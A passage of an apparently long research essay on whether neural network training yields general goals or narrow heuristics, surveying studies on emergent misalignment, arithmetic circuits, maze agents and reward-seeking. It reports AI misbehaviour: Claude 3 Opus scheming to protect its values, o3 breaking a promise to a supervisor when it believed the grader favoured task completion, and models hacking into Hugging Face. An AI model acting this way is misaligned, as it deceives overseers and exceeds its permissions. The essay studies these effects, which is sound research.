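The general solution is also simple only because of what the model learned in pretraining. It had evidently learned a broad concept that covers bad medical advice and other kinds of bad behavior, so fine-tuning could use that concept instead of building a new one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues see the origin of this concept as the larger open question.

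*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the general solution is less general than it first appeared. Li, Dai and colleagues compared 822 test prompts with the fine-tuning data, using the original model's representations of both. The further a prompt was from the fine-tuning data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship is probably weaker for single prompts.

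Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by about half on average. Li and colleagues also looked for a shared direction of misalignment in the models' internal activity. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

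This looks more like a habit that spreads to similar situations than a goal the model pursues everywhere. How far it spreads is also hard to measure. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that using longer test prompts is enough to change the results substantially.

The central finding of the 2025 study has held up better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate during fine-tuning, hoping to reach a narrow solution without a penalty. None of the 29 schedules produced a model that fit the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They tested these schedules on only one model and one data set.

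### Arithmetic and orbits

Language models seem to keep their special-case rules for ordinary arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* traces how Llama 3 8B solves problems such as 226 − 68. One neuron responds when the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron picks out the correct answer, 158, but many of them raise its score.

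About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, accounted for most of the model's performance, and 91% of them fit a recognizable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Other rules still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

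The researchers also examined Pythia at stages between its 23,000th and 143,000th training steps. Its rules accumulated gradually and accounted for its arithmetic from the earliest stage examined. They did not replace an earlier method, and no general method replaced them, so nothing like grokking took place. The researchers caution that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, and that models that read one digit at a time might learn something closer to the method taught in schools.

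*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a different account. It finds that GPT-J, one of the models in the earlier study, represents numbers on a helix, a spring-shaped curve. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into a helix for the sum, much as the small transformers added angles. Two other models also represent sums this way.

The accounts may describe the same process at different levels. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be one of many that decode the answer from a helix. But *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* treats such periodic features as only part of the mechanism, and the trigonometry study doesn't fully explain how individual components carry out the calculation. So it remains unclear whether these models implement one algorithm in a messy way or use a set of rules that share an orderly representation.

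Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for a general law in a different way. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did well, and then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets. This should have been easy for a network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation, but the predicted forces didn't follow that law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of the data to another. The researchers conclude that the model had learned heuristics specific to its task.

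In this case, a general rule as short as Newton's one-line law did not displace special cases. But a short law isn't necessarily the easiest way to predict the next point of an orbit. To use it, a network would have to work out the masses, calculate the force and then update the planet's motion, whereas it can predict well by continuing the curve.

### Why a general skill is not a general goal

Even when a general method takes over completely, the network may have no goal. The transformers that learned modular addition apply a fixed calculation to whatever numbers they receive. The training loss encoded the aim of getting sums right, but the finished network doesn't need to represent that aim. If someone damaged the part that adds angles, the network would not look for another way to reach the right answer, as an agent with the goal of answering correctly might.

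A general skill can also serve many goals, as in the agent that used the same machinery to pursue twenty goals. Grokking shows that training can replace many special cases in a network's machinery with one method, but it doesn't show that training would also replace the twenty goals with one.

Evidence about goals has to come from systems that choose between outcomes. Researchers can check whether such a system plans, and which outcomes it pursues when those that occurred together in training no longer do.

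### Planning in trained agents

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a planner in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent's designers gave it neither a search procedure nor a model of the game, but its network could run the same layers several times before each move.

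Simple classifiers trained on the agent's internal activity could predict where the agent would later walk and which way it would push each box. Changing the activity to represent a different plan changed the agent's behavior accordingly. The agent also played better with extra computation before it moved, an ability that appeared at about the same stage of training as the plans. Its planning resembled a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

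This is strong evidence that training can produce search without anyone building it in, at least in a network with a loop. But the goal was the same in every level, so the experiments don't show whether the planner could work toward a different one. It may be a procedure for solving Sokoban rather than general-purpose search.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied an agent that had to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators in a large area while seeing only a small part of it. The agent received a reward of 0.5 per step when its health, food, water and energy were all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that fell below half.

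The agent first explored in widening loops, then returned to food patches by direct routes. It tended to choose patches where it had eaten less often. Agents without a memory that carried over from step to step did much worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the agent's behavior planning-like, although it is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban experiments, in which changing the plan changed what the agent did. The behavior is also consistent with either a single goal of staying healthy or separate responses to hunger, thirst and tiredness.

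### What agents pursue in new mazes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured more systematically what agents pursue. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve trained on one object, and the other 96 went on to a second stage of training, in most cases with a different object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

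They asked whether a single score for each object could explain an agent's choices. If object A has score s(A), the model predicts that the agent will choose A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(A) - s(B))}}.$$

For example, if A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Training never rewarded the agents for choosing between two goals, so nothing in it required their choices to be consistent.

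The agents hadn't simply learned to pursue the last object they trained on. Shape generally influenced their choices more than color, and preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each object's value is the sum of values for its features. In a simplified version, training on an object raises the value of its color and shape equally until they add up to 4:

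| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Black crosses only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Black crosses, then red crosses | 3 | 1 | 2 |

An agent trained on red crosses and then on black ones values crosses more than it would after either stage alone. It values black less than if it had started with black crosses, because it already valued crosses and training had less value left to add. It would choose a red ring over a black one 73% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only black objects. The full model also lets agents learn some features faster than others. It describes each agent with ten numbers, while the agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. The researchers fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, and it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

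These agents therefore come close to the stable trade-offs that would be evidence of a single objective. But an agent would choose just as consistently if each shape and color attracted it with a fixed strength, without any goal behind the attractions. The choices also show that a short description of an agent's preferences need not match any goal it trained on. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, and trained each agent only once.

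An agent trained on Heist, another maze game, shows more clearly how one set of machinery can serve several targets. The player must collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks blocking the way to a gem. When researchers placed the trained agent in a maze without locks, where it could go straight to the gem, it still went for the blue key first in about 93% of cases.

The same parts of the network handled all four targets, with different levels of activity for each. Adding a constant to the activity of one layer made the agent go for the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still find its way through the maze. Sending it to the red key worked 52% of the time in that layer, and sending it to the gem never worked more than 50% of the time in any layer. The changes often pushed the activity outside its normal range, so they may not reproduce how the agent switches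 targets by itself.

An agent whose only goal was the gem would have ignored the keys if it understood that it no longer needed them. But keys had always come with locks during training, so this agent may never have learned when a key is useless. Its behavior fits a goal generator with a short rule, "go for the next item in the sequence", at least as well as it fits a single goal.

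## Whether varied reinforcement learning selects general motives

The agents in the maze experiments each trained on one kind of game, whereas developers of language models use reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, such as fixing software and solving math problems. This has led to a new form of the argument for a single goal, which relies less on description length. A motive that helps with every task is rewarded on all of them, not just on one as a narrow rule is. If training on each task also strengthens the motive on the others, the motive should become stronger relative to the narrow rules as the number of tasks grows.

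Most of the discussion concerns reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn reward or a good grade, and acting to get it, across many tasks. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is any unintended behavior that earns high reward. A well-known game-playing agent hacked its reward by steering its boat in circles, which scored well, but it wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of it. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might notice that it could rig the tests for its code, but write the code properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the rigging.

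### Motives that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes an AI's decisions as the result of many cognitive patterns, computations that influence what the AI does. One pattern might be "if there is trash near the center of the view, grab it". Reinforcement learning strengthens patterns whose actions lead to reward. The paper defines a motive as a pattern that favors actions predicted to lead to a certain outcome.

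Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Suppose there are ten tests and one of them is wrong. An agent that cares only about correct code passes nine, so training favors agents that pass all ten. Several kinds of agent would do that and also please the scoring model:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over how the deployed AI behaves.
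- A schemer, such as one that wants to make paperclips, earns reward to gain influence that it can use later.
- An agent with a combination of narrow motives might want to pass correct tests, pass wrong tests and please the scoring model, in the right proportions.

All of these can earn the maximum reward, so reward alone can't determine which one training produces. The result depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything other than reward that makes a motive more or less likely. Simplicity and speed are two of them, and they favor different motives:

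| Motive | Simplicity | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | One motive covers every context, which may take few parameters | The agent has to work out what earns reward |
| Scheming | One motive covers every context, and a vast number of goals would do | The agent also has to work out why reward serves its goal |
| Combination of narrow motives | Each kind of context may need its own motive | Each motive can act quickly, with little reasoning |

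The speed column makes the difference look larger than it is, since a fitness-seeker or a schemer could also use fast narrow rules for routine decisions. Another prior is the behavior a model learned from text before reinforcement learning began. Mallen and Shlegeris think this still strongly affects current models, and they don't expect even dangerously capable AIs to do whatever would earn the most reward.

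They doubt that training will produce a very long list of narrow motives, mainly because such a list does badly in new situations. When an agent first meets a new kind of task, it has no motive specific to that task. If it still knows what would earn reward, patterns that use this knowledge do better than others, and training strengthens them. They compare this to training on text. A language model learns something about each passage and something about language in general, and training reinforces the general lessons more because they apply to more passages.

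But new tasks don't always bring new incentives. Developers might use a million programming problems but only a few kinds of reward, such as tests and a scoring model. Mallen and Shlegeris find it highly plausible that a small set of motives, perhaps one for each kind of reward, would earn all or nearly all of the available reward. Similarly, ten sets of rules were enough for the agent whose 1,000 games fell into ten types.

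Narrow motives can also coexist with general ability. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model trained by Anthropic researchers that cared about exploiting flawed rewards when coding but behaved well in conversation. Even scheming can depend on context. Claude 3 Opus schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations and its long-term harmlessness in others, although it may have cared about both throughout.

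An agent with the motive that developers intend usually gets less than the maximum reward, because rewards have flaws. Developers can narrow this gap by fixing the rewards or changing the instructions. For example, if they tell a model during training that it may exploit a faulty test, a model that follows instructions gets as much reward as one that seeks reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cites this technique as one reason fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise. It also treats reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that training favors equally.

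Developers' tests also affect which motives are selected. If developers credibly offer a model high reward for harmful behavior, a reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that they will then try to train this tendency away. An agent that wants influence after deployment refuses, so it is more likely to survive the test.

"Motive" here means a way to predict behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris say they make no claim about whether the AI has internal mechanisms that correspond to motives. A network could therefore count as a fitness-seeker in their model while containing a bag of heuristics, as long as those heuristics led to the choices a fitness-seeker would make.

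### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) puts the argument about variety into mathematical form. A language model trains in many environments at once, and in each attempt it either reasons about reward or relies on local skill, meaning what it has learned about that environment. Both approaches can eventually earn a perfect score. Which one prevails depends on three things:

- The skill gap is how much more reward the model earns when it reasons about reward than when it doesn't.
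- Learnability is how fast each approach improves with practice. An approach gets practice only when the model uses it.
- Transfer is how much training in one environment changes the model in another. The habit of thinking about reward can transfer, and so can the skill of doing it well and the local skills.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over a local skill if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves too slowly to catch up. It can also win without an initial advantage if it improves fast enough to get ahead. Otherwise the model keeps using its local skill, however long training lasts.

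A simplified calculation shows how adding environments changes this. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, and g the skill gap. When p is small, an ordinary policy-gradient update, which makes well-rewarded attempts more likely, lowers 1/p in each round of training by about

$$k\,g,$$

where k is the total strength of the updates. Suppose that p starts at 1%, so 1/p is 100, and that k is 1. The gap starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 1% per round as the local skill improves. Over the whole run, the reductions add up to 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20. So 1/p falls only from 100 to 80, and p rises from 1% to 1.25%. Once the gap has closed, p stays there.

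Now suppose that there are N such environments, and that an update in one has a tenth of its effect on the habit of reward-seeking in each of the others. Local skills don't transfer at all. Then k is 1 + 0.1(N − 1). With 41 environments k is 5, and the reductions add up to 100, which is roughly enough for reward-seeking to take over. The number of environments at which this happens is the critical diversity:

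| Initial share of reward-seeking | Critical diversity |
|---|---|
| 1% | 41 |
| 0.1% | 491 |
| 0.01% | 4,991 |

Each tenfold drop in the initial share requires about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* reports the same kind of relationship, with a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. So even if a model almost never thinks about reward at first, training in enough varied environments can make the habit dominant.

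If the local skills in this calculation transferred as well as reward-seeking, the gap would close faster by the same factor, and adding environments would make no difference. *Physics of RL* also describes simulations in which environments vary in their skill gaps, learnabilities and similarity to one another. In these simulations, reward-seeking became more common with more environments if it had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

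The essay acknowledges that several of its other assumptions are unrealistic. It assumes that transfers add up, that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. The last assumption puts reward-seeking at an unrealistic disadvantage, because a model that reasons about its grader still uses the same coding skill to write the code.

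One commenter wanted the model to account for how much learning skills require. If reward-seeking works everywhere and local skills have to be learned one environment at a time, reward-seeking reaches the same performance with less learning, so training should arrive at it whatever its initial share. But if reward-seeking only works on top of local skill in each environment, it adds to what must be learned, and training should just develop the local skill further. The commenter also noted that working across environments can't define reward-seeking, since arithmetic does that too.

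Training on many tasks should strengthen arithmetic, planning and careful reading as well as any general motive. Reward-seeking and following instructions are both motives that apply to every task. Where rewards match the instructions exactly, reward-seeking has no obvious performance advantage over following instructions. It has an advantage where graders reward something else, or where thinking about the grader helps the model work out what the task requires.

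### Transfer and short descriptions

Selection through transfer is a different mechanism from a preference for short descriptions, and the toy model doesn't include the length of a motive. For example, a goal that takes 50 bits to describe might pass on a tenth of each update to each of the other environments, while a goal that takes 5,000 bits passes on half. With 41 environments, the updates have a total strength of 5 for the shorter goal and 21 for the longer one. If the two goals start out equally common and equally useful, training strengthens the longer one about four times as fast.

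Both mechanisms favor a motive that has one set of parameters the network uses in every environment. Storing the motive once makes the policy shorter than storing a separate copy for each environment, and it lets updates from every environment train the same parameters. But an agent could also share a weighted sum of twenty goals across all its tasks. That sum would have a longer description than a single goal, but it might transfer just as well.

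Simplicity bias and selection by reward also differ once the agent has mastered its tasks. A simplicity bias can still favor one policy over another that earns equal reward, as weight decay did in the grokking experiments. Selection by reward works only when policies earn different rewards, and in the calculation above it stopped when the skill gap closed. Without weight decay or something else that favors simple policies, a reinforcement learning run might never replace narrow rules that earn full reward.

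The commenter's proposed penalty would connect the two mechanisms because it would apply to each separate skill an agent maintains. In that respect it resembles the break-even calculation for the agent with N games. Without the penalty, the toy model is closer to the 2019 diversity model, though that model assumes training finds the best way to divide its effort. In *Physics of RL*, a general motive can lose because it starts out too rare.

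### Measuring how traits spread

Biologists face a similar question when a trait becomes more common because it occurs alongside whatever selection favors. The Price equation, from evolutionary theory, divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

For a language model, z can stand for how strongly an attempt shows a trait, and w for how much training reproduces that attempt. Bars mark averages, and E is an average over attempts. The first term, selection, is positive when attempts with the trait earn more reward. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself between rounds.

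For example, suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 70% of those, compared with 50% of the others. If training reproduced attempts in proportion to their success, the share with grader reasoning would rise from 20% to 14 out of 54, or about 26%. This would happen even if the reasoning contributed nothing and the model just happened to use it on easier problems.

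*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a model trained on grade-school math problems and rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into thousands of features, which they treated as the traits. To isolate selection, they kept the scores for each feature fixed during training. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately described how the features changed. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, but features with similar correlations could change by different amounts.

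This supports the idea that reinforcement learning spreads traits that nobody set out to reward. But features in solutions to math problems are very different from motives, and 20 steps of training on one kind of task can't show what varied training selects.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced a more ambitious framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their trait selection decomposition describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want to replace qualitative arguments about misaligned traits with measurable, comparable quantities, so that developers can find the pressure responsible for a bad trait and counteract it. They report tests that support the framework across several training pipelines and models.

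The framework also predicts that more varied training, with total compute held fixed, favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This is a stronger claim than the one in the simplified calculation, where each new environment added training. A rough count shows why it could be true. Spreading a million attempts over ten environments trains each local rule on 100,000 attempts, while spreading them over 1,000 environments trains it on only 1,000. A strategy that transfers perfectly can be trained on all million attempts in both cases.

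This prediction is about which strategies spread, so it doesn't settle how a network implements them. Testing the framework's account of how traits change is also different from testing this prediction. To test the prediction, researchers would need to vary the number of environments and keep the rest of the training as similar as possible.

### What the model learns first

In reinforcement learning, training can only score the attempts the agent makes. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration therefore determines which motives the reward function evaluates. If a model would reason about reward in one attempt out of a million, and training includes 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it never does so. In that case, training can't strengthen this reasoning, however much reward it would have earned. Mallen and Shlegeris say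 this is probably why many current models finish training without exploiting flaws that would have raised their reward.

Narrow rules that the model learns early can also remove the pressure to learn anything more general. Common training methods compare each attempt with the average for the same problem. If the narrow rules already earn full reward, an attempt that earns full reward by reasoning about reward is no better than average, so training does not make that reasoning more likely. In the simplified calculation, this kept reward-seeking at 1.25% permanently.

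Practice entrenches the early rules further. A model that uses its local skill in 99 attempts out of 100 gives that skill 99 times as much practice as the alternative. Likewise, a model that starts to reason about graders early, perhaps because it was trained on a lot of text about how developers train models, soon becomes good at it. Two models with the same architecture and tasks could therefore end up with different motives if they trained on the tasks in a different order.

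Brown and Young found some direct evidence of this in their maze agents, whose early preferences lasted. But those preferences concerned colors and shapes, and none of the agents could reason about reward.

New tasks can weaken the rules a model learned early. A rule that earns full reward on old tasks may earn little on a new one, which reopens the skill gap. The argument against a long list of narrow motives therefore requires new kinds of tasks to keep arriving during training. How quickly training switches between tasks may matter too. If training switches often and the tasks are hard to tell apart, the model will wrongly apply one task's rule to the next, but if they are easy to tell apart, it can keep a separate rule for each. *Physics of RL* assumes that all the environments are present from the start. Its author also experimented a little with environments of increasing difficulty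 and saw much the same overall pattern.

A motive that training selects can later change into a different one. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a schemer might become a reward-seeker, since in training it only ever needs to earn reward. The parts of the network that determine when to stop pursuing reward would go unused, and removing them would make the network simpler. In this case, simplicity bias would change a motive that selection had already made common.

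### Experiments on o3 and Olmo 3

A reward-seeker and a model that wants what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader favored one behavior and the developers another, and the other set reversed the two. If each copy then did what it had been led to believe its grader favored, the model's beliefs about the grader had influenced its behavior.

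Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model might not believe such statements in a prompt, or might recognize them as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted. They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

In one task, the model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could complete its work only by breaking it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

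| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. When it broke its promise, it sometimes acknowledged in its written reasoning that this conflicted with what its developers wanted. The absolute rates are less reliable than the difference between the two copies, because both sets of documents discussed honesty and may have made the models more honest overall.

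The trend was weaker in matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Later versions sided more with the grader on average over 14 coding evaluations, but the strength of the trend varied across evaluations. Greater skill at absorbing beliefs from documents and acting on them probably doesn't explain the whole trend. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, with no grader involved, the models' responses stayed flat or changed comparatively little over the run.

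Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with versions that had learned to cheat on tests. The average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. This fits the idea that rewarding one kind of behavior can strengthen a broader motive behind it.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes earns reward. They don't test the effect of variety, because the versions of o3 differed in how much training they had, and Højmark and colleagues didn't compare a varied run with a narrow one. They also don't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or for some further purpose.

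In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported trying and failing to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether an answer is right. The institute has published versions of the model from before and after RLVR, so vigji could apply the same method to both.

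Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The o3 versions came from within a long run at a leading company, which probably involved far more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received. Olmo 3 had also been trained on example answers and on preferences between answers, either of which could have given it habits that RLVR didn't displace. It may also have understood less well what graders are. In the toy model, any of these could keep reward-seeking below the point where it takes over. The Olmo 3 result comes from a single project vigji did during a training course, so it is weak evidence against the o3 finding, but it does count against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks will make a model seek reward.

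Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, wrote on December 6, 2026 that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. His example is an incident in which models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. He argues that training surely never rewarded that particular action, so the models must have derived it from a general pursuit of high reward. An agent with only a fixed list of rewarded habits would be less likely to invent such a plan.

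Others see signs that the motive is confined to certain contexts. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, observes that models behave differently depending on who they think is judging them. They tend to follow automated graders to the letter, and this habit may be partly separate from how they work for people. If so, removing general knowledge about graders from a model's training data could backfire, because the model might keep the habit but no longer connect it with automated graders, and start to treat people the same way. Puria presents this as a possible outcome, not the most likely one.

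Højmark and colleagues also allow that a model may seek reward on only some kinds of input. It could rely on simple habits for pleasing people in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only when a task resembles its training. "Do what the grader wants" would then be a short goal that covers many tasks, but not a compact objective. It also works much like a goal generator, since it can lead the model to be honest under one grader and break a promise under another.
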